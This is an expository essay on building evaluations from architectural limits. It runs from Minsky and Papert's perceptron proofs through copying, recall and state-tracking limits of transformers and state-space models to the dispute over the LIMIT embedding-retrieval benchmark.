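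If a test of connectedness contains only figures without holes, *E* equals the number of pieces, and the rule "answer connected if *E* is less than 2" gets every item right. The rule fails on a figure made of a ring of eight points around an empty centre and a single dot some distance away. This figure has nine active points, eight neighbouring pairs and no full blocks, so *E* is 9 − 8 + 0 = 1 and the rule gives "connected". The figure has two pieces, but the hole lowers *E* by one. A good control item has the dot touching the ring, which makes the figure one piece and the rule's answer correct.

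Adding figures with holes exposes the fault only if some of the disconnected figures have enough holes to bring *E* below 2. A connected figure always has an *E* of 1 or less, however many holes it has, so the rule gets all of those right. A test designer who put holes only in the connected figures would add a lot of variety but still miss the fault.

Minsky and Papert also proved that no other rule of this kind does better. If a predicate depends only on a figure's topology, meaning the way its parts join up regardless of size and shape, and its order stays bounded as the retina grows, then it must be a function of the Euler number. All four barred figures above have an Euler number of 1, including the two that are in two pieces, so no such predicate can distinguish those two from the others.

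### How far the proofs reach

Critics disputed which machines the theorems covered and whether the tasks mattered, but nobody disputed the theorems themselves. H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970. He objected that its machines had a single layer of association units and no feedback, while perceptron researchers were more interested in designs with several layers. In a passage quoted by Olazaran, Block wrote that Minsky and Papert had treated "what the Perceptronists took to be a temporary handhold" as the final structure.

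Block also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that they can't easily tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so sharing these weaknesses might make a machine a better model. This is a fair objection to using parity as a test of perception. But people can get the answers by counting dots or tracing a line with a finger, and the simple perceptron had no equivalent of these methods.

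Widrow, whose Stanford group built similar machines, thought Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it could do nothing. He considered their theorems "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was studying much more complicated networks. The theorems didn't cover those networks, but his group had no general way to train one with two adjustable layers. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he told Olazaran, and by the mid-1960s he had moved on to antennas and signal filters.

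Researchers had known since at least 1961 that an extra layer lets a network compute exclusive-or. One way is to add a hidden unit between the inputs and the output that fires only when both inputs are active. Each active input adds 1 to the output unit's total, and the hidden unit subtracts 2 when it fires. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is correct in all four cases.

Parity on *n* points is no harder. Minsky and Papert gave a two-layer solution in 1967. The first hidden unit fires if more than 0 points are active, the second if more than 1 are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts these signals. The network needs only *n* hidden units, but each is connected to the whole retina. Extra layers alone would not have been enough. If every first-layer unit depends on ten points and every second-layer unit combines ten first-layer units, each second-layer unit still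 depends on at most 100 points. The parity theorem therefore applies to a perceptron that uses these second-layer units as its features.

The theorems therefore hardly applied to multilayer networks with unrestricted connections. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the simple perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks, and they reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". But they added that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem.

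In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues answered with backpropagation. This method works backwards from the output error to find how much each weight in each layer contributed to it, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and small cases of parity. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that the pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced.

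Minsky and Papert replied in a 1988 expanded edition of the book. They argued that little significant had changed since 1969, and that success on small problems was poor evidence about large ones. They predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, the family of methods that includes backpropagation, would not scale up because training would be too slow, some weights would become extremely large, and the networks would get stuck in settings that no small adjustment could improve.

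Minsky and Papert were right to distrust small demonstrations, but their 1988 forecast was wrong. Today's leading AI models are multilayer networks with many billions of weights, trained by gradient descent. The theorems they proved in 1969 still hold, but they had no such proof for the forecast, which appeared in the same book.

### How the theorems became a verdict

Neural network research was already losing people and money before *Perceptrons* came out, according to the dates in Olazaran. By 1966 Widrow had changed fields, and the SRI group that built Minos had run out of money for neural networks and was turning to robotics. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he couldn't get funding for a large project, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Few people still had the means to answer the book when it appeared. These dates count against the usual story that the book killed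 the research. Minsky encouraged that story, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book "put a stop to those".

The book could still be partly to blame despite the timing, since many of its arguments were already in circulation by the mid-1960s. But Olazaran gives more weight to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. DARPA, then called ARPA, supported symbolic AI and could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, typically had $40,000 to $50,000. Symbolic AI also benefited from the rapid improvement of digital computers. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach, when the main competitor had hardly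 any funding.

The field came to treat proofs about one layer of local features as a judgment on neural networks in general. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the "official interpretation" and attributes it to symbolic AI's growing need for legitimacy. Papert gave a similar explanation in 1988, saying that the field had taken the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about surprising things that perceptrons could do.

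That account is a little generous to Minsky and Papert. In their introduction they dismissed most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", and Papert admitted that part of their motive was to stop money and effort going into misleading applications of such machines. A reader who saw the word "sterile" a few pages after a long series of proofs could easily have taken it for another result. Olazaran's view that nothing in the technical arguments compelled the outcome is also open to question. The lack of a training method for multilayer networks was a real obstacle, and it had already driven Widrow out of the field.

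Evaluators who find a structural limit today can also overstate it. The parity theorem applies to a particular family of machines, with a stated limit on the features, and it predicts at least one error on figures of a given size. If a report omits any of these conditions, its claim is much broader than the proof. Parity is also difficult for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but not because of Minsky and Papert's theorem. Researchers have to work out the limits of transformers from the transformer design itself.

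## Deriving tests from the limits of current architectures

Every architecture fixes some resource in advance, and a model will fail at a task that needs more of that resource than the model has. This includes transformers, even though Minsky and Papert's parity theorem doesn't cover them, because a single transformer layer can combine information from the whole input.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To write, it adds its prediction to the text and repeats the process. A transformer makes each prediction with a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones and collects information from those that match best. The transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, but the number of layers stays the same. Recurrent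 models, including the newer state-space models, read one token at a time and use it to update a state of fixed size. They need much less computation to process long texts, but they can't go back to a token they have already read.

### From a fixed resource to test items

The evaluator identifies a resource that the architecture fixes, such as state size or number of layers, and looks for a task that needs more of it as the input gets longer. A program then generates test items at many sizes, from far below the expected point of failure to well above it. The answers are known, and long, random items are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

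The evaluator then compares two model families that differ in the resource but score equally on ordinary tests. Otherwise, a gap on the new items might only mean that one family is worse overall. If the evaluator's reasoning is right, the two families will do equally well on small items, and their scores will diverge as the items grow.

A stricter check is to change the resource thought to limit the model. If a model fails at copying because its state is too small, doubling the state size should roughly double the length at which it fails. If that length doesn't change, something else is causing the failure.

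### Copying and the size of the state

Suppose a recurrent model has a state of 8,000 bits and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token takes 16 bits to specify. The model reads a string of random tokens and then has to repeat it from its state alone, which can hold at most 500 tokens.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result by counting. Suppose the state can take *S* different values, the vocabulary has *D* tokens and the string is *L* tokens long, so there are *D*<sup>*L*</sup> possible strings. The state after reading the string determines everything the model writes next, so the model can produce at most *S* different outputs and can copy at most *S* of the strings correctly. Its accuracy on random strings is therefore at most *S*/*D*<sup>*L*</sup>.

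In the example, this upper limit is 100% for 500 tokens but only 1 in 65,536 for 501. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a bigger model with the same state has the same limit. The limit is unconditional, unlike some of the results about transformers below.

A transformer avoids the problem because it keeps a record of the whole string. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It finds where the last *n* tokens it wrote occur in the original, then writes the token that came next. The method can fail only if some run of *n* tokens occurs twice in the string. For a random string of *L* tokens drawn from *D* possible tokens, the chance of this is below *L*²/*D*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 random letters, that limit is about 8% when *n* is 5 and 0.3% when *n* is 6.

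In practice, the counting limit may apply only to long texts. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model with a state large enough to store a text may still fail to learn how to store it, so the researchers also trained and tested models.

### How trained models copied

In the main experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, a state-space model called Mamba and an older recurrent network, the LSTM, to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. All of them eventually learned to do this perfectly, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown no difference. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than those used in training. The best transformer stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

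The test exposed a real difference between the architectures, but the recurrent models collapsed just past 50 letters, well before the point where the counting argument makes failure certain. Each letter takes about 4.7 bits, so even 1,000 letters need only about 4,700 bits, while a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000. More likely, the recurrent models had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths they trained on. The transformers' results also varied with how they encoded the positions of tokens, and those with a common encoding called RoPE did much worse on long strings than some others.

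Another of their experiments isolates memory better. The model receives a string and a short key taken from it, and has to give the tokens that follow the key in the string. If the key comes after the string, the model has to store the whole string, because it can't tell in advance which part it will need. If the key comes first, the model can store the key and ignore whatever doesn't match. The two versions differ only in the order of the string and key, so each key-first item is a control for a key-last one.

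After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, the recurrent models did poorly on longer strings when the key came last. They were perfect on longer strings when the key came first, and beat some of the transformers, so length alone can't explain the poor results.

To test whether their best transformer copied by lookup, Jelassi and colleagues also planted repeated runs of tokens in the strings. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell with repeats of five or more, as expected if the transformer was matching about five tokens at a time. Such repeats are rare in random strings but common in legal contracts and computer code, so a copying test that used only random strings would miss this weakness in the best-performing architecture.

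To see whether the difference mattered outside such exercises, they compared existing Pythia transformers with Mamba language models of similar size. Developers had trained both on the Pile, a large collection of text, and the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting it. Each model was given an invented phone book and had to give one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

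The same happened when the models had to copy passages of ordinary English, although the larger Mamba models had enough room in their states to hold the passages. Shuffling the words made the task harder for both families, but especially for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token passage correctly. Ordinary English is predictable, so a model can store it in compressed form. Shuffling removes much of that predictability without changing the words.

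### A recall gap inside an average

In the Pile comparison, equal ordinary scores hid a missing ability. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found where in the text the difference lay. They trained 17 models of five designs on the same data, including transformers, H3, Hyena and RWKV. The last three mix information from earlier tokens using patterns of weights fixed during training. RWKV can also run as a recurrent model.

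The usual measure of such models is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues scored one slice of the tokens separately. If an article mentions an obscure person by full name, a model that later meets the first name can predict the surname by recalling the earlier mention. The slice contained every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text, unless the pair was common in the training data, since a model could have memorised common pairs. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the total. For models with about 360 million weights, the perplexities were:

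| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV is less than 4% behind the transformer overall, but its perplexity on the recall tokens is nearly twice as high, while it is slightly ahead on everything else. Across the designs compared, recall accounted for 82% of the gap to the transformer on average. A transformer with 70 million weights did better on the recall tokens than even a Hyena model 20 times as large.

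In one comparison, *Just read twice* (2024) uses a similar slice but counts only pairs whose two occurrences are at least 1,024 tokens apart. The distance matters for recurrent models, which might do well on nearby repeats but badly on distant ones.

These designs had passed an earlier recall test, in which the model read a list of pairs, such as letters with numbers, and then had to supply the number for a single letter. The question always came in the same place, and the vocabulary usually had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires a model to recall many things at unpredictable places, from a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore wrote a harder version with many questions per test item and 8,192 possible tokens. After reading "A 4 B 3 C 6", for example, the model might have to supply the numbers for C, A and B in turn.

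They trained small two-layer models on this task with sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. A transformer solved it at every length with a width of 64, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The other designs got above 90% only when their width was at least the number of tokens in the sequence. A resource limit should produce this pattern, but the experiments don't prove that no narrower model could do the task.

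Arora and colleagues then tried to repair the fault by adding attention in three layers of a simplified model of the same general kind as Hyena, with about 350 million weights. They applied the attention only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35. When they instead applied attention to randomly chosen tokens, with the same amount of computation, perplexity was 6.17. This is good evidence that the models lacked a way to look up earlier tokens, because the added attention helped only when it was applied to repeated tokens.

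### Tracking shuffled cups

A transformer's memory grows with its input, but each prediction passes through the same number of layers whether the text is ten tokens long or ten thousand. A task that tests this fixed depth should therefore require a long chain of steps but very little memory.

In one possible test, a model is given five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them, and must work out the final order. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a person can keep track by remembering the current order and applying each instruction in turn. A model can't get the answer by counting how often each kind of swap occurs, because the order of the instructions matters. Swapping the first two places and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives CABDE.

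A permutation is a rearrangement. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) defines the general task as finding the single permutation that has the same effect as a sequence of permutations.

The steps can happen in parallel. A machine with many parts could combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single permutation while it combines 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Each round halves the number of permutations, so a list of 1,024 takes ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though slowly. The question for transformers is whether a fixed number of rounds could be enough for lists of every length.

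Complexity theorists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers when each gate can test whether enough of its inputs are active, much as the perceptron's response unit does. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input size, as the number of rounds does for the cups.

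In a series of papers from 2022 on, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under realistic limits on numerical precision, TC<sup>0</sup> circuits, which have fixed depth, can do anything a transformer can do in a single pass. David Barrington had proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be rewritten as a list of permutations of five items. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve the five-cup task at every length in a single pass, TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could solve everything in NC<sup>1</sup>, and TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different. If so, every transformer that has to answer in a single pass must fail at the task beyond some length.

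State-space models read tokens in sequence, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that Mamba and an earlier design, S4, are also confined to TC<sup>0</sup>. Their state updates are simple enough for a computer to calculate all of them in parallel, which makes training fast but removes the long chain of steps. In the paper's experiments, older recurrent networks with a single layer learned the five-cup task easily, while models like Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, so an evaluator who relied on the label "recurrent" would have predicted the wrong result. A modified state-space model whose updates depend more heavily on the input could also learn the task.

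A good control for this test uses the same five cups but allows only rotations, in which every cup moves the same number of places along the row and cups that run off one end return at the other. The answer then depends only on the total number of places moved, which a fixed-depth circuit can add up. The items have the same length and format as the full shuffles, and in both versions changing any single instruction changes the answer. If a model handles long lists of rotations but not long lists of shuffles, length alone can't explain the failure.

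### An assumption still unproved

The limit on transformers depends on TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> being different, which nobody has proved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) relies on the same kind of assumption and describes it as widely believed but a fundamental open problem. AI systems settled many old problems in theoretical computer science later in 2026, so the status of this one needed checking again.

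The separation of TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup> is still open, and *Applicative theories can count* (2026) listed it among the open problems in November. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model had produced by early October, and none of their titles refers to separating the two classes. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits can do more than add and multiply.

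An evaluator can therefore call copying beyond the size of the state a structural limit, but should call the five-cup limit conditional. The argument also doesn't predict the length at which a particular transformer will fail, which is a bigger weakness for practical testing. That length could be 20 instructions or 20,000, and only a test at many lengths can find it. The test would still be useful if the classes were proved equal, because the circuits might be enormous and training might never find them.

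### Written reasoning as a way out

The points above about transformers apply when the model answers immediately. If it is allowed to write out its reasoning first, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. In the cups example, the model can write down the order after every instruction. Each step then only requires applying one instruction to the previous order, which doesn't get harder as the list of instructions grows.

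The amount of writing has to grow with the task. Suppose a model could write only ten symbols, each 0 or 1, before its answer. There are 1,024 possible texts. A circuit with a fixed number of layers could check all of them at the same time, pick out the one the model would have written, and read off the answer. This works whenever the number of possible texts grows no faster than a power of the input size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses a result of this type to show that a bounded amount of written reasoning leaves a TC<sup>0</sup> model inside TC<sup>0</sup>. Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, such a model can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network at every size, which is the paper's example.

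The same paper describes another solution, in which an ordinary program calls the model. The program keeps a list of the points it has reached and uses the model only to check whether one point connects directly to another. For a network of *N* points, it needs at most *N*² such checks. The combined system finds the route, although the model alone may not be able to.

An evaluator therefore has to specify which system the test is about. A sensible design runs every item twice, first forbidding written reasoning and then allowing it, and reports both results. It also needs a generous output limit. If a model uses 20 tokens for each instruction, a list of 1,000 instructions takes 20,000 tokens, and a lower limit would make a capable model fail for a reason unrelated to its architecture.

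A model without this limit can still give unreliable answers. If it applies each instruction correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no checking, it will complete 1,000 instructions without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Its scores will still fall as the number of instructions grows, but gradually, at a rate the evaluator can predict from its accuracy on a single step.

Written reasoning doesn't overcome the copying limit. Whatever a recurrent model writes after reading the string depends only on its state at that point, so it still can't produce more different answers than it has states. Letting the model reread the text once it has the question overcomes a memory limit, and has the same effect as putting the key first in the lookup task.

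### Tasks a transformer can represent but seldom learns

With two cups, each instruction either swaps them or leaves them in place, and the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd. This is Minsky and Papert's parity task. Fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can solve it, so the argument about the five cups doesn't apply. But transformers have great trouble learning parity on long inputs.

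Theorists first tried to explain this by showing that transformers can't represent parity at all. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved this for sufficiently long inputs under two simplified models of attention. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed that some more realistic transformers can represent parity, so the difficulty had to lie in training.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the answer in parity, so its sensitivity always equals the input length. Average sensitivity is much lower for majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are 1. With 101 random bits, it is about 8, because flipping a bit changes the answer only if the vote is almost tied.

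Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can represent a highly sensitive function only with very precise weights, so that small changes to them ruin its performance. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and seldom reaches such settings. In their experiments, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those for majority hardly changed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites Chiang and Cholak's finding that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, strongly affects how well transformers learn sensitive functions.

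*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the list of tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length to include multiplying numbers and finding a median. Fixed-depth circuits can do both, so depth is not the obstacle. Written reasoning can still help because it greatly reduces the fragility. For example, each step of a running count depends only on the previous count and the next bit.

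A failure on long parity items is therefore poor evidence of a structural limit. But it is also more than an ordinary training gap, because the architecture makes the solution hard to find no matter how many examples the developer supplies. An evaluator can test whether sensitivity explains the failure by asking the model for the majority bit in each of the same strings. If the model gets long majority items right and long parity items wrong, it can read inputs of that length, and sensitivity is a plausible cause.

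### Which limits hybrids remove

The trained models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most had fewer than 3 billion weights, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The counting argument still applies to every new model that keeps only a fixed-size state.

One response to the recall gap was to build hybrids, which combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a hybrid with full attention in three layers reached a perplexity of 8.59, better than the transformer's 9.44. The counting limit doesn't apply to such a model as a whole, because its attention layers keep a record of every token. The limit applies again if the developer saves memory by restricting attention to a window of the most recent text, so test items need to be longer than that window.

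A hybrid of attention and Mamba layers can still have trouble tracking the cups, because both kinds of layer, and any fixed stack of them, stay within TC<sup>0</sup>. Such a model could pass every recall test in the suite and, if the usual assumption holds, still fail on long shuffles when it has to answer immediately. Recurrent designs with more complex updates can track the cups, but without attention they still have the copying limit. An evaluator of a new design should test both properties separately, since fixing one may not fix the other.

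Having enough memory and layers does not guarantee that a model trained on short items will handle long ones. Mamba failed just past 50 letters even though it had memory to spare, and transformers that differed only in how they encoded position got very different results. Counting bits or layers would not have predicted those failures, so tests have to vary length even where there is no theoretical obstacle.

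Designers also fix resources other than memory and depth. Many document search systems represent each document as a fixed-length list of numbers, and that length limits which combinations of documents the systems can return.

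## A worked case from document retrieval

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a search system that stores each document as a short list of numbers cannot return every combination of documents. They then built LIMIT, a document-search test made up of very simple questions based on the proof, and the leading search models failed most of them. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. That year, several other groups accepted that the models fail but disputed that the theorem explains why.

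### One vector per document

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. For most of the models in this dispute, *d* is between 1,024 and 4,096. The search system computes a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes its vector and scores each document by the dot product of the query and document vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. It returns the *k* documents with the highest scores.

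The number of dimensions, *d*, can limit which documents a query can return together. Suppose *d* is 2 and every vector has length one. The vectors then lie on a circle, and the documents nearest the query score highest. If four documents A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, the two nearest to any query are neighbours, so no query can return A and C as its top two results, however good the model is.

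Developers compare embedding models on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Its first version included BEIR, a varied set of search tasks meant to test models on subjects they had not trained on, so a high score looked like evidence of general ability. But the standard datasets test very few combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues measured how much the relevant documents of different queries overlap, and found a value of zero for Natural Questions, a widely used dataset. A model could score well on it even if it could not retrieve most combinations.

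### The bound

Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and every possible set of *k* of them is the right answer to some query. There are C(*n*, *k*) such sets. Suppose also that all vectors have length one and that the scores have a margin γ. This means that for each query there is a threshold, with every relevant document at least γ above it and every other document at least γ below. Without a margin, a tiny rounding error could change the results. The theorem states that

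*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. If two queries have different answers, some document A is relevant only to query 1 and some document B only to query 2. A must score at least 2γ above B for query 1, and at least 2γ below B for query 2. Document vectors have length one, so this is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.

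Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions is proportional to the *d*th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)<sup>*d*</sup> small ones. This bound must be at least C(*n*, *k*), and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

With 100 documents, two relevant documents per query and a margin of 0.1, there are 4,950 pairs. The logarithm of 4,950 is about 8.51 and that of 11 is about 2.40. Their ratio is about 3.55, so *d* has to be at least 4.

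The bound grows slowly. For all 1.25 billion pairs from 50,000 documents, it is only 9 dimensions at the same margin. For sets of 100 documents, the largest margin achievable for every set is about 0.05, according to a formula in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The bound is then 236 dimensions, still far fewer than leading models have.

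### Vectors fitted directly to the test

The true requirement could be much higher than the bound. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues left out the language model and used an optimiser to adjust the vectors directly. They started with a random vector for each document and for one query per pair of documents, then trained the vectors until each query ranked its two documents first. They added documents one at a time until the optimiser failed. With 18 dimensions it failed at 99 documents, so 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the theorem's bound of 4.

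Weller and colleagues argued that if this method cannot solve a task, no real model can, because a real model must also compute its vectors from text. That follows only if the optimiser always finds a solution when one exists. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different measure of training error and succeeded in much smaller dimensions. Wang and colleagues made each query vector the average of its documents' vectors, which gives the optimiser much less freedom, and still needed a dimension that grew only with the logarithm of the number of documents. The figure of 18 therefore partly reflects the training method.

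### The argument from sign rank

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used a different theorem, with no margin. It concerns a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing +1 where the document is relevant and −1 elsewhere. The table's sign rank is the smallest *d* for which *d*-dimensional query and document vectors can have dot products with these signs. Weller and colleagues proved that the dimension a search system needs is either the sign rank or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any *d* there are search tasks that no *d*-dimensional system can do.

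The table of all possible pairs is not one of them. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT, by a known result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions suffice when no query has more than *k* relevant documents. The construction uses a polynomial, as Minsky and Papert's parity proof did. Number the documents and give document *j* the vector (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴). For a query whose answers are documents *a* and *b*, take the polynomial

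−(*x* − *a* + ½)(*x* − *a* − ½)(*x* − *b* + ½)(*x* − *b* − ½)

The polynomial is positive at *a* and *b* and negative at every other whole number. Its five coefficients form the query vector, whose dot product with document *j*'s vector is the polynomial's value at *j*. This construction works for any number of documents.

The low-dimensional construction would not work on a real computer. For 50,000 documents, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues could guarantee for such vectors is about 10<sup>−20</sup>, while ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits. In the ICLR version, Weller and colleagues made the margin theorem their main result and moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix, where they note that the construction generally needs infinite precision.

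That answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that real models need more dimensions than they have. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to get within a constant factor of the best possible margin is proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). For pairs (*k* = 2), going from 50,000 to 50 million documents raises this number by only about two thirds.

### How LIMIT is built

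Each document in LIMIT lists things that an invented person likes. Each query asks who likes one of these things, such as "Who likes Quokkas?", and exactly two documents contain the answer. Weller and colleagues chose 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, and wrote 1,000 queries, each answered by a different pair. They had a language model suggest things to like, then cleaned the list down to 1,850 items without duplicates. They added random likes until all documents were equally long, at just under 50 likes each.

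The full test also contains 49,954 documents that are not relevant to any query, which a small version leaves out. Because the queries use almost every pair of relevant documents, the average query shares one of its two documents with about 85 other queries. In the experiment with directly fitted vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents.

### What the models scored

Weller and colleagues scored the models by recall@*k*, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the first *k* results.

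| Model | BEIR score | LIMIT, recall@100 | Small version, recall@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 62.76 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 62.65 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| GritLM | 57.40 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| E5-Mistral | 57.07 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Promptriever | 56.40 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 55.22 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

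Qwen3 had the best BEIR score but came second to last on LIMIT among the six single-vector models. The queries themselves are not hard, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 in the small version correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 documents.

BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. In effect, it represents each text as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Weller and colleagues attribute its success to this very high dimension, but a simpler explanation is that the queries repeat the documents' exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

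A multi-vector model stores a vector for every token of a document. For each token of the query, it finds the highest dot product with any of the document's vectors, then averages these maxima. The word "quokkas" in a query can match the same word in a document directly, whereas a single vector has to combine dozens of unrelated likes. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proved that single vectors of the same total size cannot closely approximate some sets of multi-vector scores.

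However, the models in the table use different amounts of space per document. GTE-ModernColBERT uses 128 numbers per token, or about 12,800 for a typical LIMIT document of 100 tokens. That is more than three times as many as any of the single-vector models use.

Weller and colleagues also shortened the single vectors, and scores dropped. Gemini Embedding's recall@2 on the small version fell from 33.7% with 3,072 numbers to 6.3% with 32. They took this as evidence that dimension is the limiting factor, but deleting most of a vector also destroys information the model has learned to put there. Qwen3, GritLM, E5-Mistral and Promptriever all use 4,096 numbers, yet their recall@100 on the full test ranges from 4.8% to 18.9%, so something other than dimension must account for that difference.

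### Is the data just unfamiliar?

Long lists of unrelated likes are unusual documents, so the models might have done poorly because their training data contained few of them. To test this, Weller and colleagues further trained an embedding model on about 2,000 similar examples that used none of the test's attributes. Its recall@10 reached only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries, recall@10 was 99.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar data was not the cause. But the model trained on the test queries reached 98.4% with vectors of only 32 numbers, which also counts against their own explanation.

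S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about unfamiliar data. They trained a small Qwen3 embedding model on a random part of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the rest, and recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%. But the answers to the training and test queries come from the same 46 documents, so a model could learn to rank those 46 above all others whatever the query was. Ordering them at random would then give a recall@10 of 22%, which is over half of the improvement.

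Other results from S and colleagues suggest that the model did learn this shortcut. After the training, both relevant documents were always among its first 50 results, but recall@2 was only 12%. On Atomic LIMIT, a version with different things to like, it scored zero. Training on queries that named two likes worked better, with recall@10 of 57% on LIMIT and 33% on Atomic LIMIT, so training does help to some extent. But it also reduced recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, from 63% to 38% after training on LIMIT and to 23% after training on the two-like queries. A multi-vector model trained on LIMIT got every answer right and lost only about one point on MS MARCO.

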